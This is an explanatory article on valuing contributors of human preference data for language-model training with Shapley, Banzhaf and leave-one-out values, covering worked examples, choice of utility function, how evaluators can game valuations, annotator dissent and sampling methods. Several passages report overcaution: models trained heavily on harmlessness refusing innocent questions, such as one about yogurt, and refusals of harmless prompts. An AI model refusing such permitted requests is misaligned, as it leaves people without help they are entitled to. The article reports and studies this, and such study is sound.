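# Valuing and Weighting Contributors to Human Feedback with Cooperative Game Theory

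## How can people who give feedback be treated as players in a cooperative game?

Companies train large language models partly on human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they marked. These judgments come from contract workers, volunteers, product users, and the universities and firms that publish datasets. The contributors' labels differ in care, expertise and taste. Some improve the model, some make it worse, and many only repeat what others have already supplied.

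Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might divide the result. Its best-known measure, the Shapley value, is the average difference a player makes when joining the players already in the group, averaged over every order in which the players could join. For feedback, the players are the contributors and the joint result is a trained model. A developer who knew each contributor's value could in principle use it to drop harmful labels, give some contributors more weight in training, or set pay. In *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) found all three uses, which they call selection, weighting and pricing, in work on other kinds of data.

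### From a preference pair to a trained model

The smallest piece of feedback is a preference pair. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, write it as a prompt x, two responses, and a binary label that records which response the labeller preferred. To learn from such pairs a developer needs an assumption about how preferences arise, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model assumes that every item has a hidden strength p and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 is p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = eʳ, where r is a score that may be positive or negative, turns this into

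P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, summed over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) ).

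Suppose the reward model already scores one response 2 points above the other. It then gives a probability of 0.88 to a label that agrees, and the loss on that pair is 0.13. If a contributor reverses the label, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient on the score gap is about seven times as large. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore changes the model more than a right one does, which is one reason to expect trouble even from a small share of bad feedback. The total loss also doesn't record who labeled each pair, so measuring a particular contributor's effect on the model requires a separate method.

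In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next lets the language model generate responses, has the reward model score them, and adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model (usually the language model as it stood before this stage). Direct preference optimization (DPO), the subject of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. The penalised objective has a known best solution, in which the probability π(y|x) of a response y is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels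 when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of another, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ),

with y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one. Anyone who wants to value contributors can treat the two routes alike: a set of preference pairs goes in, and a model comes out.

### Players, coalitions and the utility function

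A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a utility function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, or subset of the players. For feedback, v(S) is the measured quality of the model that results when the developer trains only on labels from the members of S. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same evaluation procedure to every coalition and treats the base model, before any preference training, as the result for the empty coalition. One can then define utility as the gain over the base model, so that v(∅) = 0. Which quality to measure is a large, separate question, but for now we can use accuracy on a target set of held-out human judgments.

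The developer forms coalitions of annotators by choosing which rows of data to include in a training run. The word "coalition" can mislead because in game theory it suggests people who could make a deal and break away together. Annotators make no such deals, since most of them never meet and they need not even know that they are players in a game.

The analyst can choose who or what counts as a player. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) allow a player to be a single training example or a set of examples, so the same definitions cover one label, everything one person labelled, or a whole dataset. Researchers have mostly studied either single labels or whole data sources. Min and colleagues estimate the effect of single labels in training sets of 15,000 pairs, using influence functions, a method based on derivatives that doesn't use coalitions. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues divide UltraFeedback,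 a public preference dataset, into nine sources by where the prompts came from.

The individual person falls between the two and is harder to measure. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives two reasons. First, preference labelling typically has no true label to check a person's answers against, because people may legitimately prefer different things. Second, the quality of the final model is a delayed and noisy sign of any one annotator's effort, since developers train on everyone's work combined. Someone who supplied 200 of a million labels may well change the model less than random variation between two training runs does. Sensible rankings of nine datasets therefore do not establish that a method can rank nine hundred people.

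### The Shapley value and its axioms

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the change in utility when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value φᵢ is a weighted average of these changes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of its members. The factor in front looks forbidding but only counts orders. Imagine that the contributors hand in their labels one after another and that the developer trains a fresh model after each arrival. There are n! possible orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them the members of S, and only they, arrive before i. The factor is thus the chance that i finds exactly the group S already there.

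This formula is preferable to other averages because it is provably the only rule for dividing the total that satisfies a few conditions, four in modern accounts.

Efficiency means that the values add up to v(N) − v(∅). If training on everybody's feedback raises accuracy by nine points over the base model, the contributors' values sum to nine, including any negative ones. Symmetry means that two contributors get the same value if they would make the same difference to every group that contains neither of them, regardless of hours worked or reputation. Under the null-player axiom, a contributor gets zero if their labels never change the measured quality, whichever group they join. A conscientious annotator who labels medical questions could get zero if the target set contains only jokes.

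Additivity means that when a utility is the sum of two scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, a contributor's value under the total is the sum of their values under each score. Ghorbani and Zou point out that test scores are usually sums over test examples. A developer can therefore split a contributor's value across test examples and see, for instance, that the contributor helped on coding prompts but did damage on requests for advice.

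Shapley originally used three axioms. Sobolev gives the original wording in *Shapley value*, and in that wording the efficiency axiom also covers null players. Some later accounts understate how much the proof depends on efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou state that the null-player, symmetry and additivity conditions alone determine the value up to a constant factor. This is incorrect, because the Banzhaf value meets all three conditions but is not a multiple of the Shapley value.

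Whether the values assigned to feedback need to satisfy efficiency, meaning that they sum to the total, depends on how they are used. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) relays the argument that values need not sum to model accuracy, because accuracy is often not directly related to money, and that a search for bad data uses only the ranking. A developer dividing a fixed budget among annotators will want shares that add up to the budget.

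### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and the other semivalues

The simplest alternative is the leave-one-out value, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which is the difference in value between a model trained on all the feedback and one trained without contributor i's. The Banzhaf value averages i's marginal contributions over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other players, weighting each coalition equally. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* that it began as a measure of influence in weighted voting.

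Both are semivalues. *Beta Shapley* (2021) defines a semivalue as any rule that satisfies every Shapley axiom except possibly efficiency. Wang and Jia cite a 1981 theorem by Dubey, Neyman and Weber, which shows that semivalues are exactly the weighted averages of marginal contributions in which the weight depends only on coalition size. To compare them, let Δₖ be a player's average marginal contribution to coalitions of k other players, where k runs from 0 to n − 1. Every semivalue is then a sum of the Δₖ with weights that add up to 1.

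| Value | Weight on Δₖ | Weights with three players (k = 0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/n for every k | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | number of coalitions of size k, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 for k = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) describes the Banzhaf weights as a bell shape that favours middle-sized coalitions. With nine players, the Banzhaf value puts 27 per cent of its weight on coalitions of four other players and less than half of one per cent on the case where the player arrives first, while the Shapley value gives each size 11 per cent. *Beta Shapley* also weights coalition sizes unequally, but it favours small coalitions, on the ground that the effect of one training example is easier to detect in them.

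### Three contributors, worked through

This invented example has three contributors, A, B and C. A and B are careful annotators who label similar kinds of prompts. C's labels often contradict the judgments in the target set. Training on each group's labels changes accuracy, relative to the base model, by the following number of points: 10 for A alone, 10 for B alone, −4 for C alone, 12 for A and B, 6 for A and C, 6 for B and C, and 9 for all three. The three contributors can join the group in six different orders.

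| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | −3 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 3 | −4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 10 | −3 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 10 | −4 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 3 | −4 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 10 | −4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.33 | 6.33 | −3.67 |

Every row sums to 9, so the averages also sum to 9, which is the efficiency property. The other measures can be calculated from A's marginal contributions, sorted by the size of the group that A joins. A adds 10 to an empty group, an average of 6 to one other contributor (2 to B, 10 to C), and 3 to the other two together. A's leave-one-out value is the last of these, 3, and its Banzhaf value is 10/4 + 6/2 + 3/4 = 6.25. C's corresponding averages are −4, −4 and −3, so its leave-one-out value is −3 and its Banzhaf value is −3.75.

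| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 6.33 | 6.33 | −3.67 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 6.25 | 6.25 | −3.75 | 8.75 |

The overlap between A and B causes the differences. Each alone brings 10 points but the pair brings only 12, so most of what one teaches the model, the other teaches too. Leave-one-out treats each contributor as the last to arrive, after the overlap has removed most of the gain. It credits A and B with 6 points in total, yet a developer who lost both would fall from +9 to −4, a drop of 13. If B's labels were an exact copy of A's, both would score zero under leave-one-out, even though the model would badly need one of them. The Shapley value avoids this because A arrives before B in half of the orders and gets the full 10 points in those. The Banzhaf figures stay close to the Shapley figures only because the weights can't differ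 much with three players.

Leave-one-out is still useful to a developer who wants to know what would happen if C were dropped today and A and B stayed. It gives the exact answer, which is that accuracy would rise by 3 points, from 9 to 12. C's Shapley value of −3.67 instead measures C's average effect across groups, most of which will never exist. It is larger in size because C does more harm in small groups, where there are fewer good labels to offset the bad ones. Without C, A and B would get 6 points each, slightly less than before, because part of their credit came from repairing C's damage.

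A negative value means that, on average, the model does worse on the target set when C's feedback is in the training data. C could be careless, malicious, or careful but with tastes the target set does not represent, and the value alone does not distinguish between these causes. Ghorbani and Zou found a similar case when they treated whole data sources as players. They valued 22 British health centres whose patient records were used to train models to predict cancer, and the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. They hypothesised that its patients differed from the general population. Age was the strongest predictor elsewhere, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly. The centre's value could therefore have been negative even if its records were accurate. Negative values are more ambiguous for preferences because,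 unlike diagnoses, preferences have no right answer.

The values also depend on what counts as a single player. If A and B worked for one firm and the developer treated the firm as a single player, its Shapley value would be 12.5, the average of the 12 it adds when it arrives before C and the 13 it adds when it arrives after. As separate players, A and B get 12.67 between them. The gap is small here, but it means that adding up the values of a person's labels does not, in general, give that person's value.

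### From Shapley's games to preference data

*A value for n-person games* (Shapley, 1953) starts from the observation that game theory assumes players can evaluate every prospect before them, including the prospect of having to play a game. Lloyd Shapley designed his value to measure that prospect, rather than to weight contributors to feedback. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, still defines it as an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". Shapley also adopted the assumption of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, that utility is objective and transferable, roughly as money is. Accuracy points are not transferable, since one contributor cannot give two of them to another. Contributors can still be ranked, but anyone who wants to pay them needs an exchange rate between accuracy points and money, which the theory does not provide.

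Economists and political scientists had used the Shapley value for decades before it was applied to training data in 2019, by Ghorbani and Zou and, in parallel, by Jia et al. in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Ghorbani and Zou were already interested in payment, and asked how to compensate each of a thousand patients whose medical histories are used to train a model that detects heart disease. According to *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), later work focused mainly on finding mislabelled examples, selecting and debugging data, and designing data markets. The value has only recently been applied to preference data. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues could value their nine UltraFeedback sources only because they found a way to train nine models instead of the 511 that a direct calculation would have required, one for each non-empty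 coalition.

### Shapley values for words and responses

Shapley values are also used within RLHF to divide reward among model outputs rather than contributors. A reward model gives one score to a finished response, without showing how much each word affected it. In *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the players are the tokens, phrases or sentences of the response. The utility of a coalition is the reward model's score for the text with the other pieces blanked out, and the language model receives each piece's Shapley value as a reward on completing that piece. *SCAR* reports faster training and higher final reward than with a single score at the end. In *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), the players are several candidate responses to the same prompt, and the Shapley value divides a reward for the whole set among them.

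Both methods use the same formula and axioms as the games that value contributors, but they take the reward function as given, so the people whose labels shaped the reward model are not players. If C's labels have distorted the reward model, SCAR divides the distorted score among the words and does not show C's effect on it.

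## What counts as a contribution to alignment?

The Shapley formula also takes the utility function v, the developer's measure of alignment, as given. The axioms don't determine which v to use, and a contributor's value can change in size, rank or sign when v changes. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues therefore describe a valuation as relative to the chosen utility, not as an intrinsic property of a data source.

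The measure often combines several aims. Tamine, Vono and colleagues consider a developer who scores a model by ν × helpfulness + (1 − ν) × harmlessness, with ν between 0 and 1. Every semivalue is linear in the utility, so a player's value is the same weighted sum of its separate values for helpfulness and harmlessness. In an invented example, contributor D is worth 4 points of helpfulness and −2 of harmlessness, while contributor E is worth 1 and 3. At ν = 0.7, D's value is 2.2 and E's is 1.6. At ν = 0.6, D's is 1.6 and E's is 1.8, so their order reverses even though their labels are unchanged. Below ν = 1/3, D's value is negative.

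Each contributor can be plotted as a point in a plane, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. The choice of ν sets a direction, and contributors are ranked by their order along it. Tamine, Vono and colleagues use this picture to define a robustness score, which measures how stable the ranking stays as the direction turns. The score is useful because a team that trains only on its most valuable examples may have to select and train again whenever its priorities shift.

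### Four candidate measures

| Utility function | How a contributor gains value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on expert judgments | Labels that make the model agree, confidently, with the chosen experts | Sound judgments from an outlook those experts don't share |
| Accuracy on held-out preferences | Labels that resemble those of the people in the target set | Harms that those people like or overlook |
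| Another reward model's score | Labels that move the model towards responses that this reward model scores highly | The reward model's own errors |
| Safety tests | Labels that change the tested behaviour | Everything untested, often including refusals of harmless requests |

Experts can disagree even where mistakes are dangerous and their judgment seems the natural standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 mental health responses that four language models had written to invented users. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and on some criteria one psychiatrist consistently rated higher than another, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point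 scale. In interviews, they explained their ratings by coherent but incompatible approaches that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context.

Averaging such ratings can produce a target that matches nobody's clinical view. A contributor whose labels exactly match one psychiatrist's could then get a lower value than someone whose labels are close to the average. Three raters are too few to show how common these conflicts are, but their disagreement does show that expertise doesn't guarantee a single target.

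Held-out preferences are judgments of the same kind as the training data, so using them as the target set avoids having to choose experts but carries over any flaws in those judgments. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that users of LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' responses, tend to vote against refusals and often for toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples raised safety by 37 per cent with no loss of general performance. If the target set were untouched LMArena votes, a contributor who supplied the corrected labels would probably be valued less for making the model safer. Datasets also differ in harmless matters of taste. Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, which the annotators of two other preference datasets mark down, so a contributor who favours jokes could rank high on one target set and low on another.

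Developers who use accuracy must also decide whether to test the reward model or the language model trained with it. Testing the reward model is cheaper than training a language model for each coalition, but scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, only roughly predicted the quality of the resulting language model. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Contributors who raise a reward model's score from 50 to 68 would therefore receive a large value for an improvement that users might never notice.

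Scoring responses with a separate reward model requires no new human judgments. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues used three such models to value their nine UltraFeedback sources. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses from the base model, found the one each coalition's training would most favour, and averaged the reward model's scores for the chosen responses. The sources' values were broadly consistent across the three reward models, except that ShareGPT and UltraChat stood apart from the other sources under UltraRM. UltraRM comes from the same paper as UltraFeedback, so its scores are not an independent check on that dataset. Because all 16 responses come from the base model, the design gives a source no credit for teaching the model to write something new.

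*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a plainer failure with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained with heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a held-out reward model gave them negative scores. Contributors whose labels encouraged the refusals would tend to have positive values under the first reward model and negative values under the second.

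Safety tests measure behaviour directly, but results on one test may not carry over to another. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from the same Anthropic dataset. On average, the models became 31 per cent better at recognising immoral acts, but agreement with stereotypes rose by 150 per cent, truthfulness fell by 25 per cent and leaks of private information rose by 12 per cent. Toxicity barely changed. By the efficiency axiom, the contributors' values must sum to the effect of the whole dataset, so their total would be positive under the ethics test and negative under the truthfulness test. Most of the damage to truthfulness arose in a preliminary stage, when the models learned to imitate the preferred responses, so the total also depends on whether the utility function counts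 that stage.

Many safety tests count only refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared models trained on two versions of the same preference labels. The revised labels cut refusals of harmless prompts by 2.99 percentage points, but refusals of toxic prompts changed by only 0.24 points, a difference too small to detect. A developer who tested only toxic prompts would conclude that the revision contributed nothing. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces refusals to training pairs, warns that refusal is only one component of safety.

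### Choices that leave the final model unchanged

A developer who has settled on a measure still has much to decide. Tamine, Vono and colleagues valued the individual examples in eight public datasets twice, once by accuracy and once by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. With Shapley values, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings (1 for the same order, −1 for an exact reversal) was 0.95 on a breast-cancer dataset and −0.47 on a credit dataset, where nearly three in four pairs of examples switched order. With Banzhaf values, the two rankings agreed more closely on seven of the eight datasets, including the credit dataset (0.87), but less closely on the eighth.

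Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, identify three kinds of choices that move credit from one data point to another without changing which model the developer ends up with.

The Shapley value depends on how well a model would do when trained on data from small coalitions, which have so little data that no sensible developer would use the normal training procedure. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a regression with 100 variables, which has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. An analyst might use a different method for small coalitions, or treat them as if they had no data. A popular software package for data valuation ignores coalitions of fewer than five by default, whatever the dataset.

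In the worked example, A and B are careful contributors whose labels overlap, while C's labels often contradict the target set. Suppose the developer decides that one person's labels are too few to train on and uses the base model for every group of one. Each contributor alone then adds 0 points, while the larger groups keep their scores.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, groups of one trained normally | 6.33 | 6.33 | −3.67 | 9 |
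| Shapley, groups of one count as the base model | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

C's value has turned positive, though the final model and all the labels are the same. A alone now scores 0 and A with C scores 6, so C gets the credit for making A's labels usable. Having only three players exaggerates the effect, since groups of one carry much less weight when there are hundreds of players.

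The scale of the score is another open choice. Squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, so a developer can use either to choose a model, but they divide credit among contributors differently. Suppose squared error falls from 9 to 4 when one contributor joins and from 4 to 1 when the next does. On the squared scale, the first contributor is credited with a reduction of 5 and the second with a reduction of 3. On the square-root scale, the error falls from 3 to 2 to 1, so they receive equal credit.

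A contributor's value also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Diehl and Wilson use net benefit, which is the true-positive rate minus w times the false-positive rate, where w = p/(1 − p) and the analyst chooses p. For refusals, a true positive would be refusing a harmful request, and a false positive would be refusing a harmless one. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises w from 1 to 1.5, which lowers the value of contributors who teach the model to refuse too much. Few developers could say with confidence whether p should be 0.5 or 0.6.

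### How an evaluator can search for a favourable answer

An honest evaluator has no principled way to choose a utility function, and a dishonest one can exploit this freedom. The simplest way is to list several defensible utility functions, compute everyone's values under each, and adopt the one that gives the favoured contributors the highest values. Diehl and Wilson show that this search takes little computation compared with the valuation itself.

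To find the best cutoff for small coalitions, the evaluator saves the average utility of the sampled coalitions of each size, with and without each player. These averages determine the players' values at every possible cutoff, with no further training. To choose the error penalty w, the evaluator computes one set of values from true positives and another from false positives. The favoured group's total is linear in w, so the best w is at one end of the permitted range and the evaluator only needs to check the two ends.

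Diehl and Wilson measured the possible gains on five tasks with logistic regression and ridge regression, treating each data point as a player. They changed one kind of choice at a time and scaled the payouts to average 1. On the credit data, varying the small-coalition cutoff changed the median record's payout by about 5 between its worst and best case, and some records' payouts by up to 15. The choice of utility function also determined whether 2 to 5 per cent of all points ranked in the bottom tenth. If a developer discarded the bottom tenth of a 1,000-point set, that choice would decide whether 20 to 50 points were among the 100 discarded, even though it does not affect the final model.

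Nobody has run the same experiment on people who label preferences. Diehl and Wilson tested random groups, each containing a tenth of the data, and found that an evaluator could favour a chosen group as a whole. One person's labels also form a group, so this result makes it less likely that gains and losses within them would cancel out. However, Diehl and Wilson's models are far simpler than a language model.

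The Banzhaf value gives little weight to small coalitions, and its rankings were much steadier than the Shapley value's when the treatment of those coalitions changed. It did no better when the scale of the score or the penalty for errors changed. Leave-one-out is more resistant. It uses only the full group and the groups with one player missing, so rules for small coalitions don't affect it. An increasing rescaling of the score changes the sizes of the differences but not their order, because v(N) is the same for everyone and the rescaling preserves the order of the v(N∖{i}).

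This protection is partial. Leave-one-out still depends on the target set and on how heavily each type of error is weighted, and in a large group the differences it measures can be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Because it needs only about one training run per contributor, an honest evaluator can repeat it under several utility functions, but a dishonest one can also search for a function that gives the result they want.

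### Noise in the target set

An evaluator can also shift the values unintentionally, through the quality of the target set. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the features of the held-out examples but not the labels, as someone might do to protect privacy. They valued individual training points with nearest-neighbour models, which classify a new case by the labels of the most similar training examples. On artificial data and six real datasets, the Shapley values shrank towards zero as the noise grew, and fewer were positive.

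The noise changes which training points are nearest to a held-out example. Near the boundary between two classes, a small shift brings in neighbours with different labels, and positive and negative contributions cancel. Far from the boundary, the prediction stays the same, but the credit spreads over other points and fewer have a positive total. The average would probably fall somewhat anyway, because a model usually scores worse on distorted inputs and, by the efficiency axiom, the values sum to the full model's measured gain.

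The number of positive values drops, so the values don't all shrink in proportion, and rankings and shares of a fixed budget can change. A developer who discarded everything with a negative value would discard more data because the target set was noisier. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the values separately for boundary and other examples, but it uses the values from the clean target set as its standard, and an evaluator who had those would hardly need the correction. Their experiments also don't show whether the same thing happens with reward models or language models, which have no fixed list of neighbours to reorder. For preference data, the closest analogue to their noise would be garbled prompts or responses rather than wrong preference labels.

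### Has a dissenting contributor done anything wrong?

C's negative value could have come from carelessness or considered disagreement, and it is often impossible to tell which, even from the labels themselves. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines hate-speech labels, notes that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split may reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post.

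Real differences between annotators are common. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that groups of annotators seemed to follow. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the model changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators regarded this as unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), men's and women's toxicity ratings of identical responses differed by 18 per cent. Training that preserved disagreements also reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than training on majority votes did. A developer who removes dissenters as noise may therefore make the model worse, even on an ordinary safety measure such as toxicity.

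Whether a dissenting annotator has failed at the task depends on what the task was. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator can have.

Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgments to cases that the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI described its InstructGPT project this way in 2022, and it used 75 per cent agreement with its researchers as a soft threshold for selecting annotators. For extension, the right target set consists of labels by the designers, and a persistently negative value means that the contributor isn't doing the job. This may not be the contributor's fault, because instructions to choose "helpful, truthful, and harmless" responses don't specify whose idea of harm to apply, and someone who sincerely applies their own has followed the instructions.

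Under *evidence*, annotators report something the designers don't already know, which may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A dissenter with a negative value on such a question is mistaken if the target set is right. But the target set can also be wrong, and the only pharmacist among the contributors could then have the lowest value despite giving the best labels, so the developer has to check the dose. People exposed to a particular harm may also notice it when others don't, which is why Coyne wants diverse annotators even for factual questions.

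The evidence may instead concern what a community thinks, for instance whether a joke is offensive. A dissenter who honestly reports a minority view has then done what the developer asked, and a negative value indicates a badly built target. Suppose 70 per cent of a community prefer the first of two responses. The model gives that response a 95 per cent chance of being preferred when trained without the dissenters' labels, and a 70 per cent chance when trained with them. If the target records only the majority verdict, the dissenters raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.36, so their marginal contribution is negative. If it records everyone's vote, they lower the average loss from 0.93 to 0.61, so their contribution is positive. If performance is measured by accuracy, their contribution is zero, because the model picks the majority's response either way.

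Under *authority*, a representative group of annotators has standing to decide how the model should behave. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies. A contributor with a negative value here was outvoted, which isn't misconduct. The majority may still decide the question, but expelling dissenters for their votes would destroy the representativeness that gives the group its authority. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has no such authority, and that a group needs random or representative selection and the developer's consent to be bound by its decisions. Crowdworkers hired for convenience don't meet that standard.

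Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different questions because they call for different roles. The same reasoning favours valuing contributors separately on each kind of question. A contributor could have a low value on house style, where the designers may overrule them, and keep full standing on offensive language. A single overall value would hide this difference. It could also encourage what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", in which a developer appears to hand decisions to annotators but keeps control of them. A developer does something similar by choosing the target set and then presenting a dissenter's removal as if a formula alone had determined it.

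### Would publishing the utility function help?

A developer could reply that all measurement involves choices, and that contributors can challenge a choice if the developer publishes it and they agree to it in advance. This addresses the secret search, because an evaluator who commits to a utility function before seeing any values can't pick the one that favors a friend. But the commitment has to cover every choice that matters. C could not have known from "accuracy on the target set" whether to expect −3.67 or 1, because the value depended on the rule for groups of one.

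Diehl and Wilson doubt that transparency is enough while the evaluator can choose any function, and suggest agreed procedures for specifying utilities, records of how an evaluator built them, or standards for particular fields. But contributors who can guess their values will favour the function that pays them most, and a majority can agree on a target set that undervalues a permanent minority. Publication lets the minority see this but not change it. A contributor who suspects a mistake also can't easily retrain a language model to prove it, and publishing the target set to make checking easier would encourage people to tailor their labels to it.

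It would be more useful for developers to publish the range of values each contributor receives under several defensible utility functions. Diehl and Wilson point out that the algorithms for gaming a valuation could be used to find its weak spots. The sign of C's Shapley value depends on how small groups are treated, so it is a poor reason to remove C. C's leave-one-out value is −3 under both rules, which is a better reason, provided that the model ought to follow the people whose judgments make up the target set.

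## How are the values computed without training a model for every group?

A developer could value A, B and C exactly by training seven models, one for each non-empty group. With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, since each player is either in a group or out of it. That means 511 groups for nine players, just over a million for twenty, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred, so exact calculation is infeasible for any sizeable workforce of annotators.

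Lin and colleagues express the total computation as the number of groups whose utility the developer measures, multiplied by the average computation needed to measure one. A developer can reduce the first factor by sampling groups, or the second by scoring a group without training a model on its labels. Sampling works with any utility function and training method. The substitutes for training take far less computation, but they change either what the values mean or how the developer has to train.

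### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over orders of arrival, so a developer can estimate it from a random sample of orders, much as a pollster estimates a vote. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, set out the procedure for games in general. For feedback it looks like this:

1. Draw a random order of all the contributors.
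2. Train a model on the first contributor's labels, another on the first two contributors' labels, and so on up to the full group.
3. Record how much the utility changes at each arrival.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each contributor's changes.

Evaluating one order of n contributors takes n training runs and yields a marginal contribution for each of them. The example with A, B and C shows the effect of sampling very few orders.

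| Orders sampled | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, A, B | 10 | 2.5 | −3.5 | 9 |
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 6.5 | 6 | −3.5 | 9 |
| All six (exact) | 6.33 | 6.33 | −3.67 | 9 |

In the first sample, A arrives before B both times, so A gets all the credit for what their labels have in common. The second sample pairs an order with its exact reverse, so each arrives first once, and the estimates are close to the true values. Lin and colleagues list this pairing, known as antithetic sampling, among the standard ways to reduce error without adding runs. The values in every row add up to the correct total because the changes within any single order sum to the full group's gain. A developer could therefore divide an entire budget after sampling only one order, but the shares could be badly wrong.

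Most of the training computation comes late in each order, when the groups are large and adding another contributor usually changes the score little. Truncation avoids much of this computation by stopping training once a group's score comes within a chosen tolerance of the full group's score. The developer then records zero for the contributors remaining in that order. Lin and colleagues found that people who use truncation usually combine it with sampling, as Ghorbani and Zou did.

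Truncation biases the values, and with feedback this bias can hide the harmful contributors the developer is looking for. The full group in the example scores 9, and A alone scores 10. With a tolerance of 1 point, the developer would stop after A when A comes first, and so would not see C lower the score. Over all six orders, C's value would come out as −1.33 instead of −3.67, and A and B would get 5.5 each. Harmful contributors make early stops more likely because they lower the full group's score to a level that a few good contributors can reach alone.

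### How many orders are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true mean. Let r be the width of the range that contains all of a player's marginal contributions, m the number of sampled orders and ε the error the developer can tolerate. Maleki and colleagues apply the inequality to get

Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/r²).

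Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted chance of a larger error, and solving for m gives

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose a contributor can change accuracy by anything from −10 to +10 points, so r = 0.2, and the developer wants each value to within one point (ε = 0.01) with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). Since ln 40 is about 3.69, the bound requires 738 orders. With 100 contributors, each order takes 100 training runs, for a total of up to 73,800 runs. Truncation would reduce this total, and so would storing the scores of groups that come up more than once.

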